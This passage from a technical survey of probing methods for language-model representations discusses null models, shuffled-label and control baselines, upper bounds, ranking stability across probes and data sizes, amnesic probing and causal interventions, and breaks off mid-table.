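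BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. Each probe had 768 inputs and about 900 sentences to learn from, so the test could easily miss a real difference, and BERT's advantage did increase in the later layers. The paper gives a similar warning about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word vectors and survives random layers, so a layer can contain it without being better than a random network. For location, the difference of 25 standard deviations is certainly not chance, but it could still be small, because the random networks' scores may vary very little, so a report should give the difference itself as well as *p*.

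The result also depends on what the researcher randomizes. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing only the layers above the trained word vectors tests what the trained layers added. The paper suggests other null models, such as a partly trained version of the model or a random rotation of its vectors. But a rotation wouldn't help test the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe could rotate its weights in the same way and make the same predictions.

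### Shuffled labels and a minimum margin

The null model that takes the least compute keeps the network unchanged and shuffles the labels among individual examples. The probe's score on held-out text then shows what chance alone produces.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used shuffled labels to judge whether 25 models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Their probe subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of the grammatical ones to get a direction θ. It labels a new sentence as grammatical if θ · *x* > 0, where *x* is the sentence's centered vector.

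They fitted the probe to 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets from another benchmark, each about a particular construction. They repeated this 100 times with different samples of sentences, and did the same with shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful on a dataset only if it met two conditions:

- Its average accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, by a *t*-test with a correction for the number of tests.
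- The difference was at least 5 percentage points.

The margin is necessary because 100 repetitions can make a trivial difference significant. If accuracy varies by about 2 points from one run to the next, a difference of 0.6 points would pass an uncorrected test. Li and Kim chose 5 points by checking probes at a position where they could not detect the error. "These dogs likes to jump" becomes ungrammatical at "likes", so the vector for "dogs" can't reveal the mistake. Probes at that position scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled-label probes, so a 5-point difference is well outside that range.

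By this standard, the smallest model, Pythia-14m, succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets and Qwen3-14B on 94.0%. Every run used the same test sentences, so the *t*-test accounts for variation in the fitting sentences but not in the test sentences.

Beating shuffled labels rules out only chance. A grammaticality probe could still pass by detecting how probable a sentence is, for instance, since ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable. Li and Kim needed separate experiments to test such alternative explanations. When they fitted the probe to *improbable* grammatical sentences and *probable* ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, so probability can't be the main explanation. They also tested grammaticality probes on datasets about other properties, such as plausibility and truth. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% of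 tests on grammaticality. Li and Kim concluded that the probes detect mainly grammaticality, mixed with some more general sense of whether a sentence is acceptable.

### A classifier that ignores what the model computed

Braun used a baseline made from the text itself to look for contamination, meaning that a model has seen a benchmark's test questions during training. The method is to train a probe to distinguish the benchmark's questions from similar ones that the model has not seen. If the model has memorized the benchmark, its vectors might differ between the two sets. But the questions may also differ in topic or style, and the probe will use those differences too.

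The baseline is therefore a classifier that uses only differences between the texts. Its features include short sequences of characters, text length, the share of digits, averages of uncontextualized word vectors, and probabilities from a separate language model. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 on WikiMIA, a common test set for this kind of work. WikiMIA's "seen" and "unseen" texts come from different periods, so they are easy to tell apart without any memory of them. Braun's procedure gives no verdict on such data. On texts from the training and held-out parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance level.

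Braun found that subtracting the baseline classifier's accuracy from the probe's can fail badly. In simulations with no contamination, the difference gave a false alarm 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features weakened the baseline by making it harder to learn from the same number of examples. Its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which made the probe look better in comparison.

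Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Each layer ℓ gets a weight *w*_ℓ, and the weights add up to zero, so

Σ *w*_ℓ × (accuracy_ℓ − baseline) = Σ *w*_ℓ × accuracy_ℓ,

and the baseline drops out. Surface differences may also be easier to detect at some layers than at others. To correct for this, the procedure runs the same analysis on two groups of unseen texts that differ on the surface about as much as the real sets do, and subtracts the result.

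This correction was noisy. In one test, the model's developers had deliberately put some test questions into its training data seven times, and the result looked significant (*p* = 0.0075). But the correction varied a great deal across random splits, and when Braun included this uncertainty, *p* rose to 0.0745. None of the tests showed contamination, even for a model trained on the questions 50 times. This may mean that such models have no linear signal of familiarity, or only that the procedure isn't sensitive enough to find it. In either case, a baseline estimated from data needs its own error estimate.

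### Upper bounds

Comparing a probe's score with an upper bound, which Belinkov also calls a skyline, helps avoid blaming the representation for a low score when the task is hard or the labels are unreliable. His review lists three upper bounds: human accuracy, the best published result, and the accuracy of a model trained specifically to predict the property from the text. For example, people scored 81.2% on the replaced-word task, so the translation network's 73.2% is a better result than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

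Probes can score above these upper bounds. For tense, Conneau and colleagues took their labels from an automatic parser. One of them checked 200 sentences, found that 85.0% of the labels were right, and used this figure as the upper bound. The probe on the translation network scored 89.5%, and the probe on averaged word vectors scored 89.1%. With only 200 sentences checked, the bound could easily be off by 5 points. A probe can also exceed the bound by learning the parser's mistakes. This probably happened with a network trained to output parse trees from the same parser. The probe on that network scored 95.1% on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, where the bound was 88.0%.

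A dedicated model trained on the same labels as the probe avoids this problem because it can learn the same mistakes. It is also a fairer comparison than the best published result, which may come from a system trained on far more labeled data. But a probe that matches the dedicated model shows only that the vectors preserve the information needed for the task in a form the probe can use.

The same predictor can be a floor for one task and a ceiling for another. The classifier that counts words got 41.9% on top-level phrases, compared with 81.9% using the translation network's vectors. On the task of identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, the classifier got 97.8%, compared with 58.3% using the network's vectors.

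## When a comparison depends on the probe or the data

Comparing two representations avoids many of the problems of absolute claims, but the ranking can still reverse if a researcher changes the probe, the amount of data or the score.

### Rankings that survive a change of probe

More complex probes often raise scores without changing the ranking, as in the 2018 studies that Belinkov cites, including one by Conneau and colleagues. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that read DNA, ranked models on 13 tasks with linear and multilayer probes. The same five models came top with both, and no model's average score changed by more than 0.052 (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy in preliminary experiments but did not change the conclusions.

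These results are reassuring about the choice between a linear and a multilayer probe. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested more choices by running nine English probing tasks on seven sentence encoders, with four kinds of probe and six training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. They then measured how well the encoders' scores under one setting correlated with their scores under another.

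| Probes compared | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and multilayer | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Multilayer and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Multilayer and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Logistic regression, a linear probe, agrees fairly well with the multilayer probe. Most of the disagreement comes from naive Bayes, an unusual choice of probe that treats every number in a vector as independent evidence. The figures also somewhat overstate the disagreement, because they include pairs of settings with different amounts of training data and because Eger and colleagues counted any correlation with a *p*-value above 0.2 as zero. With only seven encoders, that rule sets correlations of up to about 0.55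 to zero.

The most stable setting was logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences. The least stable training sizes were 2,000 and 100,000, and 100,000 is the standard size in Conneau and colleagues' benchmark. But "stable" here means similar to the results at other sizes, and we expect sizes in the middle of the range to do best on that measure. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking their region of stability for a "region of truth".

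They then used roughly this setting for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. On most tasks, the encoders' English scores did not clearly correlate with their scores in the other languages. Some of the datasets were small, and several encoders had to be rebuilt for each language, so part of the mismatch may be noise. Still, the ranking of encoders in English is weak evidence of how they rank in other languages.

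### ELMo's two layers

The best-known reversal is in Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's two contextual layers. The table also includes the untrained recurrent network they ran on ELMo's word vectors.

| Representation | Linear probe: part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Multilayer probe: part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
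| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Selectivity is higher only because the probe's control task accuracy is 6.0 points lower on layer 2 than on layer 1. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the probe is more accurate on layer 1 because of word identity.

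Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to argue that layer 2 learned something about parts of speech, even though it is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network with the linear probe and 0.1 points less accurate with the multilayer one. They reason that probes on layer 2 cannot rely on word identity as they can on the untrained network, so they must use something that ELMo learned. This is plausible for the linear probe but less convincing for the multilayer probe, which still learned 88.2% of the random labels from layer 2.

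Pimentel and colleagues would compare the layers with a stronger probe, since they want to know how much information each layer contains. The multilayer probe narrows layer 1's lead from 0.6 to 0.3 points. A perfect probe would probably find no difference, but that result would not help a researcher who wants to know which layer makes parts of speech easier to extract.

Conditional probing is better suited to that question, and Hewitt and colleagues found that it roughly halved layer 1's lead. The best reading of all these results is that parts of speech are slightly easier to extract from layer 1, and that its lead in ordinary probing came partly from word identity.

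The two layers differ more clearly on dependency edges. The bilinear probe scored 89.7% on layer 1 and 84.5% on layer 2. In Hewitt and Liang's table, its selectivity was also higher on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2). Only the multilayer probe was more selective on layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0), although Hewitt and Liang write that every probe was.

### Small training sets and short vectors

When Kunz and Kuhlmann cut the training data, probes named grammatical relations better from BERT's uncontextualized layer than from layer 6. The uncontextualized layer also gave better results with up to 512 training examples when the probe had to decide whether one word depended on another, but layer 6 gave better results with more data. We might expect the opposite pattern if layer 6 represents grammar more directly, with its lead growing as the probe gets weaker.

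Kunz and Kuhlmann also shrank the probe's hidden layer from 64 units to as few as one. This nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy between the two layers being compared, because a probe with so few units did badly on both. Results from the most restricted probes tended to vary a lot across the five random seeds, so they consider significance tests necessary. They advise against relying on a single restricted probe and suggest plotting accuracy against the degree of restriction.

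Vector length can also reverse a ranking, as it did when Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled ELMo's word vectors by copying them. The copy gives the probe no new abilities. If the probe's first layer has weights *w*₁ for the vector *h* and *w*₂ for its copy, it computes

*w*₁ · *h* + *w*₂ · *h* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂) · *h*,

which a single set of weights could do as well. But each training step adjusts both sets, so their sum moves about twice as far. This is probably why the copy helped early in training and made almost no difference by the end. If so, a higher learning rate might have had much the same effect, and researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each representation.

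Short vectors can have an advantage too. *Does My Representation Capture X?* warns that they may reach their best accuracy with a simpler probe, which makes them look better than longer vectors when all the probes are simple. Since the bias can favor short or long vectors, the safest comparisons are between vectors of equal length, such as those from two layers of BERT.

### How many examples a comparison needs

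A small test set can produce a ranking by chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated how many examples a reliable comparison needs. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the examples on which two probes differ:

χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the number of examples that only the first probe labels correctly, and *b* the number that only the second does. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on 1,000 sentences *a* is 60 and *b* is 40. The first probe is 2 points more accurate and χ² is 4.0, which is just significant. With the same proportions on 250 sentences, *a* is 15, *b* is 10 and χ² is only 1.0.

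Zhu and colleagues then repeatedly sampled test sentences to estimate statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. The usual target is 0.8. In the table, GloVe is an average of uncontextualized word vectors, and the probe is logistic regression unless stated otherwise.

| Comparison | Task | Test sentences that gave enough power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | Detect two swapped words | 256 |
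| GloVe with and without random noise (variance 0.1) | Tense | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
| GloVe with and without weaker noise (variance 0.03) | Tense | up to 16,384 |
| Logistic regression and a multilayer probe, both on BERT | Detect two swapped words | 16,384 were too few |

The training set was always four times as large as the test set, so part of the gain in power may come from better-trained probes. There may be no real difference in the last row.

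The paper also gives a formula for choosing a training size from a small pilot study. The formula calculates how many examples would be enough to keep each probe within a set distance of its best possible accuracy. That distance is half the difference in accuracy between the two probes. For BERT and GloVe, the result ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot, although about 16,000 were enough in practice.

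The formula also undercounts the possible probes. A linear probe with 769 weights of 32 bits each has (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible settings, but the paper uses 2³² × 769. With the correct count, the recommendations would be roughly 350 times larger and of no practical use. The power simulations don't depend on this count and are the more useful part of the paper.

### A different score, a different winner

The choice of score matters most when the property is a structure, such as a sentence's dependency tree. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix *B* such that

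‖*B*(*h_i* − *h_j*)‖² ≈ number of links between words *i* and *j* in the tree,

where *h_i* and *h_j* are the two words' vectors. The predicted tree is the one that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared this probe with a simple parser that learns a matrix of the same size. They trained the parser only to make the correct tree the shortest one, not to predict every distance. They ran both on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages.

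The parser recovered a larger share of the correct links than the structural probe in seven of the nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. But the structural probe scored higher in all nine on the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

For example, suppose four words form a chain, A–B–C–D, and a parser gives linked words a distance of 1 and all other pairs a distance of 10. It recovers every link, so it scores 100% on the first measure. Its rank correlation is only 0.95 because it gives A the same distance from C as from D, although D is farther away. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues converted both sets of predictions into trees and measured the distances within those trees, the average difference in rank correlation shrank to 0.0006.

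This experiment compares two probes on one representation, so it does not show a ranking of representations reversing. Such a ranking could reverse in the same way if one representation separated linked from unlinked words very well while another recorded all the distances roughly. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer the share of correct links, partly because researchers understand it better. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes it as the usual score for structural probes and also calculates it separately for each grammatical relation, which can reveal differences that an average over all relations would hide.

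### Measures without a trained probe

A researcher can also look for a property without training a classifier, for example by checking which vectors are close together. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) calls such measures indicator tasks. Its experiments on methods for erasing a property from a model's vectors show that indicator tasks and probes can give contradictory results.

A method meant to remove gender bias from BERT's vectors for words such as "engineer" and "lipstick" appeared completely successful when tested with a linear probe, but words still had neighbours with a similar bias. The probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, while the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

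The other experiment compared two ways of erasing grammatical features such as tense and number. The first removes one feature from the vectors before working on the next, and the second works out all the changes on the original vectors and applies them at the end. The indicator task uses sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", and picks the word whose vector fits least well with the others. "Strolling" is the grammatical outlier and "bumped" the outlier in meaning. These are the English results:

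| | Original vectors | One feature at a time | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on grammatical features (F1 score) | 92.8 | 46.4 | 64.2 |
| Grammatical outlier picked (%) | 9.4 | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| Outlier in meaning picked (%) | 77.5 | 41.1 | 88.7 |

Erasing one feature at a time removes more grammar than erasing them all at the end when measured by the probe's score, but less when measured by the indicator. Results in Spanish and Hebrew show the same pattern. *Is Probing All You Need?* accepts the indicator's result over the probe's.

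The rise from 9.4% to 20.2% needs some caution, because each word would be picked 25% of the time if the vectors held no information. Erasing one feature at a time damaged the information about meaning, which may explain much of the rise. Erasing everything at the end also scored better on a second measure, based on the outlier's position in the full ranking, so the indicator's result does not depend on this figure alone.

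Both measures can be right, because the probe tests whether a linear function can still recover the features, while the indicator tests whether the features still affect which vectors are close together. Both experiments used only linear probes, so they don't show that trained probes in general would miss what the indicators detected. Belinkov treats methods like these indicators as parameter-free probes, at the simple end of the range. *DirectProbe* (2021), another example, groups the vectors by label and assigns each new vector to the closest group.

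### Predicting whether a probe is stable

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a way to predict whether a linear probe will be stable. The method multiplies each vector by its own transpose and averages the results into a matrix Γ. The main directions of this matrix are those along which the vectors are largest on average. Huang assumes that the *k* leading directions contain the property. An estimate of these directions from a limited sample satisfies

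sin(angle between true and estimated directions) ≤ Δ / gap,

where Δ is the error in the estimate of Γ, and the gap is the difference between the strengths of directions *k* and *k* + 1. The probe counts as stable if Δ is smaller than the gap. In practice, a researcher can estimate Δ by splitting the data in half and comparing the two matrices.

If Δ is a quarter of the gap, the directions are off by at most about 14 degrees. If Δ is just below the gap, the angle could be almost 90 degrees, so narrowly passing the test guarantees very little. Huang's practical guide suggests using enough data to bring the ratio of Δ to the gap down to about a half. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a probe can fail the test and still be stable.

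A more serious problem is that Γ, as the main text defines it, does not depend on the labels. With the same vectors and the same *k*, the test gives the same result for tense as for part of speech, even if tense lies in weak directions outside the first *k*. The theorem also assumes that the best weights within those directions are known, but a real probe has to learn them from labeled data. Huang tested the condition only on synthetic data, where the transition to instability came at about 500 examples. For now, training the probe on several samples and with several seeds is a more direct check.

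### Which comparisons are sturdy

A comparison is most reliable when it holds across probe families, training-set sizes, random seeds and scoring methods, and uses vectors of the same length. Few studies test all of these. *DirectProbe* cites a proposal to report results from at least logistic regression and a multilayer probe. A plot of accuracy against training size or probe complexity, like those by Pimentel and colleagues in *Pareto Probing*, shows where the ranking of two representations reverses.

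In Hewitt and Liang's results, the comparison between ELMo's layer 1 and an untrained network passes more of these tests than the comparison between ELMo's layers. On dependency edges, layer 1 beat the untrained network in accuracy by 9.8 points with the bilinear probe and by 6.0 with the multilayer one. Its selectivity was also higher, by 11.0 and 8.0 points. Only an unusual probe or dataset would probably reverse this result, whereas the difference between layers 1 and 2 on part of speech is small and depends on which score is used.

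A ranking that reverses can still be informative if the researcher reports the conditions under which it holds. For Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiment, it is accurate to write "layer 6 gives higher accuracy than the uncontextualized layer once the probe has more than 1,024 training examples." A reader with only 500 labeled examples can then see that they should use the uncontextualized layer. "Layer 6 makes grammatical relations easier to predict" is too general because it omits the number of training examples.

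## Decodable information and information the model uses

A model uses information in its vectors if that information has a causal effect on the model's output. A probing score can't show whether the model uses the information, because the researcher calculates the score without looking at the output. Belinkov calls this a disconnect between the probe and the model.

No baseline can show whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. Suppose that a vector consists of two numbers, *a* for sentiment and *b* for tense. One model's last step computes 3*a*, another's computes 3*a* + 2*b*, and the two models are otherwise identical. Only the second model uses tense, but both produce the same vectors, so every probe and control task gets the same score on both. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change *b* and see whether the output changes.

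### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, then probed for that property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is constant in this control dataset, so it can't help a network choose an answer. The researchers built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

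For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data. They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict each property. The probes used sentences from Conneau and colleagues' benchmark, in which both values of the property were equally common. The verbs and nouns that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorizing them would not help.

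| Probing accuracy in % | Tense: ordinary data | Tense constant | Subject number: ordinary data | Number constant | Object number: ordinary data | Number constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Recurrent network, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Recurrent network, maximum of states | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
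| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Making the property useless never lowered the score by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that all these networks started with. When the recurrent network with averaged states started from random word vectors instead, its accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was similar whether tense had varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

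Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect whether *c* was present with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks were just as accurate on the task but gave lower probing scores, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

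These results show that a probe can find a property that was never useful in training, but they don't quite show that the networks ignored it. A network that has seen only past-tense sentences has had no reason to learn to ignore tense, so its answers might still change if it were given a present-tense sentence. It is also unclear whether the networks trained on ordinary data used tense. If they didn't, we would expect similar scores anyway.

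### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* tests use more directly, by removing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how well BERT can still predict words. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*, so that *w* · *h*′ = 0.
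3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat, until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

The repeated removal is called iterative nullspace projection. Any change to the vectors might do some damage, so the study has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the model the true labels as extra inputs and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy then recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

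The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probing accuracy (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With true labels added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
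| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The paper concludes that a property's probing accuracy does not correlate with its importance for word prediction. The rank correlation across the six properties was smaller than 0.1. But six properties are a very small sample, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. Removing more directions always did more damage to word prediction. If we count only the damage beyond that caused by removing the same number of random directions, the rank correlation rises to about 0.6, which could still be due to chance. The data therefore don't show whether probing accuracy and importance are related.

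Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet removing this information didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. This result holds only for the layer and setting tested. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase starts and ends lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. Removing them from the middle layers did more harm.

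BERT's mistakes suggest that the part-of-speech removal affected part-of-speech information specifically. With the 12-tag set, accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. General damage to the model would probably not cause this kind of mistake.

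The layers where probes are most accurate are not always those where removing the information does the most damage. When BERT could see the word, probes predicted its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11. This conflicts with Tenney and colleagues' pipeline, which places part of speech in the early layers. When the word was hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes became accurate only towards the last layers.

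### What else the removal takes away

Removing a property can damage a model even if the model never used that property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for linear probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest training example.

Suppose a vector has two numbers, *m* and *p*. The model's answer depends only on whether *m* is positive, and *p* carries the gender of a text's author. A probe learns to predict gender from three texts by women, (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 5), and three by men, (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −5). The sign of *p* gives the right label every time. But a probe that uses only *p* has a margin of 1, while one that weights *m* and *p* equally has a margin of 1.41, so training favors equal weights. Removing that direction subtracts (*m* + *p*)/2 from both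 numbers, which turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1). This reverses the model's answer for that text, although the model never used gender.

According to the proof, the probe uses *m* whenever *m* also separates the labels of the examples nearest the boundary. Repeating the projection enough times can destroy all the information in the vectors.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a property, by keeping it constant in the training data. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words like "never". After repeated projection, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the property and the correct answer were correlated in the probe's data. Stopping when accuracy first dropped did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, it left the classifier relying on the property more than it had at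 the start. They conclude that amnesic probing would lead researchers to believe wrongly that such classifiers use the property.

The control with random directions would probably not detect this error, because random directions rarely overlap with the features the task needs. The control with true labels might, since knowing an author's gender would not restore what the model had lost about contradiction. But the labels can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the removal. In *Amnesic Probing*, adding the 12 part-of-speech tags raised accuracy on hidden words to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%, because the true tag of a hidden word gives BERT information it would otherwise have had to guess.

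More precise removal methods give quite different results. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For each label, mean projection subtracts the average vector of all other words from the average vector of the words with that label, and removes the resulting direction. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after removal, with the result of random removal in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

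| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this rerun, repeated projection needed 765 projections for the 45 tags instead of the original 585, and removing random directions then did more harm than removing the tags, so that part of the original result did not hold up. Mean projection and LEACE needed only 45 directions, and removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. This is better evidence that part of speech and dependency labels matter for BERT's predictions, but the effect is much smaller than it first seemed. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points in the original study, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

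Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not test phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. This matters less than it might seem, because repeated projection removed phrase boundaries from the last layer without doing any harm, even though the method tends to remove too much. That suggests the model does not use phrase boundaries in that layer.

Even a method that perfectly removes the linear information about one property has to remove some information about properties correlated with it. A linear probe can do better than guessing whenever the average vectors for two labels differ, so the method has to make those averages equal. If nouns are longer than determiners on average, and the vectors encode word length linearly, this also removes some of the information about length.

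Linear removal can also leave part of the property behind. When *Amnesic Probing* removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Later layers can evidently rebuild the property from what remains. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a property, unless the researcher also checks that the property is still missing in later layers.

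### Changing vectors with a probe's help

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, found evidence that probes can identify features a model does use. They studied how a recurrent language model makes a verb agree with its subject, for example in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". They trained probes to predict from the model's internal states whether the verb should be singular or plural.

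The probes tended to fail on the same sentences as the model. Probes on the second layer's memory cells were right 91% of the time when the model went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 65% when it preferred the wrong one. This is probably as close as comparing accuracies can come to showing that the model uses the information. But a confusing sentence could cause both failures even if the model didn't use what the probe detects.

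The researchers therefore changed the states. They stopped the model just after the subject, measured the probe's error against the correct label, and moved the state *h* slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new *h* = *h* − 0.5 × (gradient of the error with respect to *h*).

Then they let the model read the rest of the sentence. In the example, the model had slightly preferred "suggest", but after the change it preferred "suggests", while its predictions for the other words hardly changed.

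The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on real sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The test set has only 41 real sentences, so the first gain is about three sentences. The second gain, about 18 out of 369, is more convincing, although the nonsense sentences are all variations on the same 41.

Giulianelli and colleagues used the correct answer to decide which way to move the state, so they had not found a practical way to improve the model. This doesn't weaken the causal evidence, because the model's choice of verb changed when they changed what the probe reads. A comparison with random changes of the same size would make the result stronger.

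The intervention alone would not show that the model normally uses the information, because pushing a state in some direction might change the output even if states rarely differ in that direction on ordinary text. But the probes had already shown that the states differ between singular and plural sentences. The probing result would not be enough by itself either, but the two results together support the claim.

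### Ease of extraction and later use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked whether how easily a feature can be extracted from a model predicts whether the model will use it after further training. They fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In each of 20 datasets, a target feature, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, always indicated the right answer. A spurious feature, such as sentence length, usually occurred with it.

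The researchers then added training examples in which the spurious feature appeared without the target, and recorded how many a model needed before its answers were almost perfect. A model that needs many such examples tends to rely on the spurious feature. They measured how easy each feature was to extract by its description length, and calculated the ratio

description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target feature.

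A high ratio means that the target is relatively easy to extract. The higher the ratio, the fewer extra examples the models needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier of the two to extract, models often learned to use it even if the training data gave them no reason to prefer it.

This doesn't contradict the results on control datasets and phrase boundaries. Lovering and colleagues predicted which of two useful features a model would adopt in further training, not whether a finished model uses everything a probe can find in it. They also calculated description length without freezing the model's weights, so the measurement is itself a kind of fine-tuning. That makes it less surprising that the features a model learns quickly during the measurement are also the ones it adopts in further training. They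 acknowledge that they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes this preference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) uses nearly the same measure and reports a similar preference in models trained by reinforcement learning.

### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to match claims about a model's internals to the evidence they need. The rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. Their example is a chat model that refuses some requests.

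| Rung | Question | Claim that a positive result supports | Claim that it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
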